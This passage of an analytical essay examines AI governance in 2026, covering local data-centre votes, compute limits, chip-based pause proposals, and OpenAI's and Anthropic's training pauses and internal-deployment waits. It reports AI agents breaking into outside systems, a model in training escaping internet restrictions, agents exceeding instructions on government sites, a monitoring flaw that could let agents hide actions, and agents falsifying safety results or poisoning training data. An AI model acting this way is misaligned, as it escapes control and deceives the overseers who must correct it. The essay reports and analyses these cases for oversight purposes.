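Local voters have also used their power to refuse data centres. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

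These votes differ in force. Five of the approved measures are full bans and twelve are partial bans, some of which apply only to large sites. Three, all in Maine, are six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results are not binding. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters defeated four proposals to rezone residential land for industry, which keeps data centres off those sites without banning them elsewhere. Grove City, also in Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

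Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity demand, noise and land use. These are reasons to oppose a particular building, so a resident who objects to the noise may not mind the same computers being installed fifty miles away.

The vote in Trenton, Ohio, is the best test so far of whether a refusal holds once construction has begun. About 80% of voters there backed a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The property developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre, reportedly linked to Amazon's cloud business, and sued the city nine days after the vote. Prologis argues that the city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres and then approved the plans, and that Ohio law protects developers who have valid permits and have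 spent heavily because of them (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). If Prologis wins, the ban will apply to future data centres but not to the one that prompted the vote, which the city council could have refused more easily in 2025.

A month after the election, it is too early to say how much capacity the votes have stopped. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) argues that developers will build in places that cannot refuse. This is an opinion, but it is plausible because developers need land and electricity and seldom need a particular town. Ohio's more than 200 existing data centres continue to operate. The votes have probably moved some projects and delayed others. If many more places follow, the remaining sites will become more expensive and delays will grow longer.

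Local refusals also affect the contracts described above. If a contract depends on the supplier getting regulatory approval, voters in a small town who block a permit may end the AI company's obligation to pay, which the company could not have ended on its own.

### How far 100,000 chips go

Governments that want to limit AI through its hardware need to know how quickly a given number of chips can train a model. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and uses them at 40% of that speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they deliver

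100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

The company passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.9 days and 10²⁶ after about 29 days, and reaches about 3.1 × 10²⁶ after 90 days. An inspector who visited once a month could miss an entire run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

A local limit on a data centre's power can slow a big training run, but it still allows the training of models that some governments already treat as powerful enough to need special rules. A leading chip of 2023 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A 25-megawatt site, the largest that Trenton now allows, could run about 18,000 of them. They would need 16 days to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and a little over five months to pass 10²⁶. Newer chips would be faster because they do more work with the same electricity.

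Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could do with 10²⁵ FLOP what had once taken 8 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 is an example. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to a common rule of thumb that multiplies the number of weights active at any moment (37 billion) by the number of pieces of training text (14.8 trillion) and then by six. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's original GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier and did worse than V3 on most tests.

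Reinforcement learning makes it harder to define what counts towards a limit on training, because most of the computing can go into the model's attempts at a task and not into adjusting its weights. If a rule counts only the adjustments, or only pretraining, a company can stay under the limit and still use a great deal of computing to make the model more capable. A rule that counts everything requires an inspector to add up work done over many months, perhaps in several data centres and on several versions of the model.

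Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. Each piece of text takes roughly two FLOP per active weight to produce, so a model with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to produce a million pieces, which is one fifty-millionth of 10²⁵. A limit on training would not affect a single long answer. It also would not stop a company from using all 100,000 chips to run copies of the model on AI research, which over 90 days would take as much compute as the 90-day training run above. Aguirre's proposal deals with part of the problem by also capping how fast a model runs.

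### Proposals to halt AI through its chips

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. They ask what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI work worldwide and rate each measure by how ready the technology is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and shutting down factories all rate high, which means there is no technical obstacle. Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres rates medium. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use rate low, because there is no working prototype and important parts of the design are unsettled.

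The simplest plan Barnett and colleagues discuss is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival governments could check fairly easily that production had stopped, without having to work out what a particular computer was calculating. They think one country might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, and that it could delay dangerous AI by decades without controls on existing chips or on research.

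That last claim looks too optimistic. They cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years, or about threefold a year, so every year of waiting leaves a much larger stock of chips outside the moratorium. Better algorithms would then make that stock more useful. If the halving time of eight months held for ten years, the same chips would be more than 30,000 times as useful. It probably would not hold, because researchers need computers to test new methods. Old chips would also wear out without replacements. Even so, a delay of decades seems to require either limits on research too or a lot of luck.

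Barnett and colleagues describe an emergency response, followed by worldwide monitoring of chips, for a crisis in which governments act only after AI has done serious harm. Officials might have to limit how people run existing models as well as stop new training. They would also need to keep dangerous model weights from leaking and ban some research on algorithms, which could mean monitoring individual scientists.

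*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine three kinds of control. Changes to the chips would limit how much they can compute or how many can work together. A registry would record where each chip goes and who buys it. Laws would restrict exports and production. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

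They compare the process to income tax. A government first sets the rules, as a tax code does. It then prevents most violations, as an employer does by withholding tax from wages. A renewable chip licence like the one Aguirre proposes would do this, and the chip could check it offline. Inspectors then audit supply chains and computing records to find those who cheated.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the compute limit to keep up with better algorithms, using broad tests of ability. The limit would fall when a new model matches existing performance with less compute. This is sensible, but regulators would again depend on tests that may miss what a model can do, which a compute limit should avoid. The limit would also fall only after someone had found the better method.

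Millions of chips already in use have no built-in licence system. To control them, a government would have to replace them, register them or guard the buildings that hold them. Secure new chips would take years to design and install. Someone would eventually try to break the licence system, and a state that controlled its own chip factories could leave it out. Inspections can make cheating slower and more expensive, but a small secret data centre is much harder to find than a large one, and better algorithms make small data centres more useful.

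Others may object to the power such a system would create. An authority that can switch off the world's AI chips could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also shut down a hospital's software or a rival country's industry. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. They argue that controlling chips now would be less intrusive than controlling finished models later, when officials might have to monitor laptops and individual researchers. That is a good argument for building the registry early. Countries can build it before they agree on when to stop scaling, and each new shipment of chips makes it harder to build.

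## Starting, pausing and resuming a training run

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be publicly verifiable and cover all the main companies, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

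No leading developer announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, though he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In November he told the *Financial Times* that the company was working on GPT-5. OpenAI may therefore have gone about six months without a larger training run, roughly what the letter asked for, but only because it had no such run ready to start. In the meantime Anthropic released Claude 2, Google released PaLM 2 and Musk launched his own AI company.

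The letter's signatories had no authority over the people who approved training runs, and the companies faced few consequences for ignoring it. Governments responded with summits and reporting rules but imposed no moratorium.

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. The letter did not call for an immediate stop, but by the end of November OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run.

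### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI first slowed down after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and several other services, an incident it disclosed in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

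On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The company therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also voluntarily informed the White House.

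OpenAI has not made clear when the two-week pause began, and it did not answer when asked, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 inferred in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026) that the pause began at least two weeks before the announcement. If the pause was over by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August, three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, presents the pause as a response to that conclusion, but the dates make this doubtful unless the company was already acting on early test results.

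OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Altman, Pachocki or a committee had the final word, or whether anyone objected. Altman defended the decision in a public post, quoted by SmarterX, an AI consultancy, in which he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety work. According to 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, he also told reporters that no single event had been decisive. He pointed to several research findings that showed models behaving in unintended ways to varying degrees while their abilities grew faster than researchers had expected.

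According to 杨, Pachocki said OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had not used them in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in because the company had underestimated the model.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the slowdown, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many tasks that involved Astra. OpenAI said it wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before the large run went ahead, but it published no test or figure that would decide whether the run could proceed. It planned to involve outside organisations later and, for the time being, judged its own readiness. Forlini also notes that OpenAI had not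 yet published its full technical account of the break-in, which made it hard to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI said the work had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. The new monitoring is a continuing expense. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is substantial at OpenAI's scale. The company did not estimate how far behind schedule the slowdown had put it.

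OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards, although it had just announced a slowdown. A company can finish and sell one model while holding back a larger run that would lead to a more capable one. Reinforcement learning on models intended for release had stopped for only two weeks. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new security requirements by 18 August, and OpenAI was moving the rest to more secure systems. The largest reinforcement learning run was still only planned, and OpenAI did not say which model it was for. The slowdown probably delayed Astra, but outsiders cannot tell by how much because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

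### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company had argued that training was safe partly because the model could not reach the live internet and monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, but it acknowledged a gap in those controls after the incident.

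The public learned of the wider pause at the end of that week. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September. A few hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September rather than to those from the summer.

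Training resumed on 1 October. The affected run was therefore idle for about 11 days, while the wider pause may have lasted only six. People who speak of an 11-day pause are probably counting from the incident, so their figure may be too high for the other runs.

Before resuming, OpenAI said it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were clearer than those in August because they concerned a known fault. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about, and the company fixed them before it restarted training. The pause was useful, but it also showed that the company had been training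 models in an environment with several weaknesses besides the one it had just discovered.

OpenAI ran those tests itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which OpenAI had let them carry out earlier in the year. They found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes.

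OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone who relied on the company's announcements had good reason to think the pause was still in force. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is still refusing to train a model or has resumed. Other activity would have offered few clues, since the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September as planned.

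### Anthropic's later start to pretraining

Anthropic had also interrupted some training over the summer. After three incidents disclosed in July, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. It announced the pauses on 1 September, when most of the training had already resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Some high-risk environments stayed closed until people had reviewed them or installed better monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

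Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for these models than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Most of that time is for improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights from theft. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

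Amodei writes "we" and does not say whether he, the board or a research lead made the decision. The delay applies only to the start of one pretraining run. Anthropic can still use its existing models and train them further, and Amodei did not announce a general halt to research. The run can start only once the company meets its new standard, but the announcement includes no test for that, and the words "at least" allow a longer delay.

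Anthropic may be easier to check than OpenAI was in September. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. They could in principle see whether pretraining had started, but he does not assign them to decide whether the new standard has been met. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also promised a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve its successors.

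The public learned of the delay in the month the run would have started, whereas OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's summer pause had largely ended by the time the companies announced them. The early announcement is useful because employees, evaluators and journalists know what to look for in January. As of early December the run is still on hold, so nobody knows how long the delay will last.

### How much progress a few weeks represent

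METR estimates how long a task AI models can handle, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time of this measure at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a delay of *d* days pushes the whole curve back by *d* days, then without the delay the horizon on any given date would have been longer by a factor of

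2^(d/110).

The table applies this to the three cases, with an imaginary model that has a 20-hour horizon after the delay.

| Delay | Length | Horizon without the delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September, wider pause only | 6 days | 20.8 hours | 4% |
| OpenAI, September, counted from the incident | 11 days | 21.4 hours | 7% |
| OpenAI, August, reinforcement learning | 14 days | 21.8 hours | 9% |
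| Anthropic, pretraining | 42 days | 26.1 hours | 30% |

By this measure, OpenAI's September pause made little difference. A researcher testing two models with horizons of 20 and 21.4 hours might not be able to tell them apart. A six-week delay is more noticeable. Amodei calls it very substantial because the leading American companies follow one another so closely, and the calculation supports him if the delay moves the curve back by six weeks.

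It may not, because other research continued in all three cases, and some of it would make the large run faster or better once it began. If only a third of a company's progress depended on the paused work, in six weeks it would lose the equivalent of two weeks, or about 9%. A company that planned to use the same chips for something else may lose even less.

The loss could also be larger than the table shows. AI models now do part of the research that produces the next models, so if one model is late, researchers can't use it until later, and its successor may be delayed even more. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off capability work when it announced its delay, which should slow it further while they are away.

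METR's estimate describes the best models from the whole industry, so one company's pause shifts that curve only if the company was about to produce the next leading model. If a rival produces a similar model on time, the paused company loses its place and the frontier stays roughly where it would have been. The percentages in the table are best treated as rough upper estimates of how much each pause reduced the company's own progress, though compounding could push them higher.

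### Restraint, repair or convenience

OpenAI paused training in September mainly to fix a safety barrier rather than to train less. A model had got through the barrier, so the company repaired it, tested it and resumed training. OpenAI went further than it had to by pausing more than the affected run. But its safety argument had depended on the barrier that failed, and other runs may have relied on it too.

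OpenAI's security work in August was a response to a failure, although Forlini reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI went further by holding back its largest reinforcement learning run before it had begun, because it wanted more evidence about how the model would behave before training it harder. This is close to what supporters of pacing ask for, but a full assessment would require knowing when the run eventually started and what had changed by then.

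Anthropic's delay is the clearest claim to restraint, because no incident forced it, but it is also the hardest to verify. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and computing power for reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company described a routine gap between runs as a safety measure. Altman's remark in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 raises the same problem, since a company between runs can look cautious without delaying anything.

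Another commenter replies that Amodei made the announcement so publicly that someone would probably blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. This reasonably answers the suspicion that Anthropic is already secretly pretraining the model. It is less reassuring if the run was going to be delayed anyway for ordinary reasons, because no employee would have a clear lie to expose. An outside evaluator could settle the question by comparing the schedule from before the decision with how the reserved chips were used in November and December.

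A shortage of computing power could give a company another reason to wait, because pausing training frees chips to serve customers. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses computing power. Neither company has cited a shortage, though, and the timing offers little evidence of one at Anthropic, which began paying for its capacity from Microsoft in November 2026, the month the pretraining run would otherwise have started. Anthropic may still have lacked the particular chips a large run needs, but that is speculation.

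There is better evidence of public pressure. Condon describes lawmakers and technical experts pressing AI companies to slow down as reports of misbehaving agents accumulated. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, which gave them a reason to look responsible to investors and regulators. The pauses also came after a letter from the companies' employees. An X account that many people believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher called the pauses a possible success for that letter and asked the companies to act next time before anything went badly wrong.

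The US government did not force either company to pause. If anything, it opposed slowing down, and President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". This makes the pauses harder to explain as obedience to the government. OpenAI may still have expected worse treatment from customers, investors or a future Congress if it continued after a series of incidents.

Some critics think the companies were advertising. 财联社 introduces the August announcement as American AI companies' latest fashion for showing off how powerful their models are. The suspicion is fair, because a company that says its model is too dangerous to train any further is also telling customers that the model is very capable. The announcement may have served as publicity, but publicity alone would not have required OpenAI to move research onto new systems or devote so much computing power to monitoring.

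Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, makes a more useful criticism. He told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing, and that companies should use the extra time to install serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. His criticism applies even if the companies meant well. In each case, they decided for themselves when to pause, what counted as ready and when to tell anyone. A company can make good decisions that way for a while, but outsiders can't plan around them, and nothing obliges the company to make the same decision next time.

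The cases support the claim that people at OpenAI and Anthropic can stop important training for days or weeks, even when rivals are close behind and large computing bills are due. The fatalist view that competition makes any refusal impossible is too strong. But OpenAI resumed training after each pause or prepared to do so, and Anthropic plans to start its next run within months. The cases don't show what either company would do if the safety work took a year.

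### Whether a training run is still one event

The 2023 letter assumed that a training run has a beginning and an end, so a company could be asked not to start one. This described GPT-4 reasonably well, since pretraining was its main expense, but it fits the pauses of 2026 less well.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on some models, delayed the start of a larger run and suspended some uses of frontier models in research, but it continued smaller training runs. Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company closed the riskier environments and could continue training the same model in others. Whether Anthropic "paused the run" depends on whether "run" means all of the model's training or only its training in particular environments.

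Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training a model from using it, because the model has to attempt each task, much as it would for a customer, before the developer adjusts its weights. If only weight adjustments were banned, the developer could still run the model on research tasks and save the results for later training. A ban on running the model with tools would stop much reinforcement learning, even if the ban didn't mention training. OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and tool use, which made it harder to continue the work by calling it something else.

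Work on successive models also overlaps. Suppose a company pretrains a model in spring and improves it with reinforcement learning until the following winter, releasing an update every month. If it postpones pretraining the successor from November to January, customers will still get their monthly updates during the delay and will notice it only when the successor arrives late. The effect of Anthropic's decision will be hard to see before some time in 2027, and by then many other things will have changed.

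Pretraining is still the easiest stage to treat as a single event, because somebody has to reserve the chips for it. A large reinforcement learning run can have a similar starting point, as OpenAI's decision to hold one back shows, but a company can more easily divide it into smaller runs that start without approval from senior leaders. To understand what a pause covers, a reader therefore needs to know which models it applies to, whether it includes reinforcement learning and tool use, and what the company will do with the chips in the meantime.

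OpenAI has also added a way to stop training that does not depend on a single meeting. Its automated monitors now watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nolan describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves it to the teams. An Anthropic tool goes further in one respect, because it automatically ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment, and then alerts a person.

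As written, OpenAI's procedure meets several of the tests of a real decision point. Particular teams receive the facts quickly, the criterion exists beforehand, and the teams stop the work by default when they are unsure. Outsiders can't see how often they stop it or whether a manager restarts it soon afterward. The procedure also responds only to misconduct by the model. A model that became far more capable while behaving well would not trigger it, so somebody would still have to decide whether to start the next large run.

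## Using a new model inside the company, and releasing it

Using a new model inside the company and releasing it to the public are separate decisions. The people who built the model are its first users, and they can start using a saved copy before training has finished. The company can then use the model for months before releasing it, or keep using it after deciding not to release it.

Internal use can do harm outside the company. OpenAI had not released the model whose escape from a test environment led to the August slowdown, as Heath reported. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes less visible dangers of having AI agents do a company's research. An agent could falsify the results of a safety experiment, slip dangerous examples into the next model's training data, or use computers meant for experiments on its own projects.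 When the paper was written, in April 2025, government safety institutes tested models only before release and had no way to monitor those in use inside companies.

There are still good reasons for employees to use a model early. They find faults that customers would otherwise find, a few thousand employees are easier to supervise than millions of customers, and safety researchers want the best tools too. It is harder to say how soon a new model should help build its successor.

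### Three ways to wait

Amodei's November essay describes two limits that Anthropic has placed on itself and proposes a third for the whole industry. The first applied to a single model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited its use during further testing, while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Some employees could therefore use the model during the delay. The quoted passage doesn't identify the model or say how long the delay lasted. Customers could not have noticed the delay, so outsiders have little evidence of it besides Amodei's word. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic who could check the next such delay.

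The second limit is a trial 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on capability research, which aims to make future models more capable. During the wait, Anthropic's staff can test the new model, and older models can continue the research. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the rule as covering only research on future models, so the new model could presumably write product code or help with safety work from the first day. Johnson writes that Anthropic will "experiment" with the wait, and the company could presumably end it at any time.

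Amodei would also like a law that makes every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Anthropic's trial, the law would forbid this kind of work, but for longer, and no company could gain an advantage by skipping the wait. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models with no person involved.

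Any such rule must separate capability research from other work, which companies will find hard to do. A better simulated environment for teaching a model to behave safely may also make the model more capable. Software that keeps chips busy speeds up every later training run, even if its author wrote it for another purpose. The starting date also matters, because a company that counts from the first usable copy will finish its wait sooner than one that counts from the end of training, and perhaps before training ends.

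A wait also limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next one. The table shows that limit, assuming all the other work takes no time. The last column shows how much the best models' time horizon would grow during the wait if it kept doubling every 110 days.

| Wait | Where it comes from | Most new generations in a year | Growth in time horizon during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
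| 14 days | Anthropic's trial | 26 | 9% |
| 60 days | Lower end of Amodei's proposed law | 6 | 46% |
| 90 days | Upper end of Amodei's proposed law | 4 | 76% |

Developers still need months to build a new generation of models, so a limit of 26 generations a year doesn't slow them down. It would start to if AI cut the work to a few weeks. The longer waits would have an effect sooner. If a company finished a new model every 90 days and had to wait 90 days to use it, its capability research would always depend on the previous model, which people would have had three months to study.

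Waiting to use a new model delays research more when the model is a bigger improvement. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, researchers who wait 14 days get through what would have taken 11.7 days with it, so they lose 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, they lose 15. If the new model doubles the speed of research, they lose 7 days in the shorter wait and 45 in the longer one. Companies will therefore be most tempted to cut the wait short when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when they most need to examine it, so there is good reason to require the wait by law.

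A fixed wait gives people time to look for problems, but if the model starts capability research on day 15 unless somebody objects, the default is still to proceed. The rule would be stronger if a named person had to approve the work based on the test results. Gangwar reports that Anthropic also plans risk assessments for internal training. These could supply the criterion for approval, provided that a bad result stopped the work.

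### How much of the research AI does

The waits matter because AI already does a large part of this work at Anthropic. According to the company's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

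These figures measure who does the work, not how fast the models improve. The 26% estimate also relies on Anthropic's own Claude models to help judge how much work Claude had done.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled why faster coding may do less for research than the volume of code suggests. Suppose that researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that each project needs both in fixed proportion. If coding becomes *s* times as fast, total output grows by a factor of

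1 / (0.5 + 0.5/*s*).

If coding becomes ten times as fast, output rises by a factor of about 1.8, and it can't more than double however fast coding gets. Kwa presents his modelling as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

By that reasoning, the amount of code could at most double too, so an increase of more than 45 times doesn't fit the simple model. Engineers may now need to do much less other work for each line of code. They may also be writing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write when it took more effort. More code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Someone discussing Kwa's argument describes a team that can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

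Surveys of researchers are not much better. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic relied partly on asking its staff how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and framing, among other problems. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

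### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half METR staff working full time for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

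The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the gap, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

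METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

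Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. But the public still has to trust a small team that did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

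An earlier example shows why outside access is useful. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly increased research speed but had not doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

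The direction of the evidence seems clear, since even the lowest estimate is above one. The size is much less certain, so I would not build a rule that works only if the true value is exactly two.

### Fewer decisions for each step forward

When research speeds up but meetings stay on the same schedule, people make fewer decisions for each unit of progress. Suppose a board reviews a company's research every three months. If research moves 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's central estimate, each meeting covers 5.7 months of progress at the old pace, and the board would have to meet about every seven weeks to keep up. At the lowest estimate of 1.1 times, each meeting covers 3.3 months of progress, and at 2.9 times it covers nearly nine.

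The share of small decisions that people check falls much faster. An engineer might have spent an hour a day in 2024 checking colleagues' code. If the amount of code per engineer is now 45 times as large, she would need 45 hours a day to check the same share. She has to read a small sample, trust automatic tests or let another model do the checking.

The number of the largest decisions per generation need not fall, because somebody still has to reserve the chips for each pretraining run. But if a generation takes half as long, people have half as much time to make each decision. A waiting period helps because it sets a minimum time that does not shrink as research gets faster.

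People can sometimes make fewer decisions without losing control. A research lead who chooses the goal and examines the results may understand a project better than one who reads every line of its code, but only if she can tell when the results are wrong. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and not to let AI assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. They also discuss a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system could improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a person signs a plan that Claude wrote, relying on tests that Claude ran, the approval is only a formality.

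Clymer and colleagues set the first of their two thresholds at the point where losing AI agents would hurt a company's software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may be close to that point. If the pace of model improvement has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would cut the pace by about 40%. Losing half the staff might slow it less if the company kept its best people and all its computers. The comparison is rough because METR measured how fast models improve, not how productive researchers are. But Clymer and colleagues also warned that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and a company that started the day they published would not have finished yet.

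### GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that replaced it

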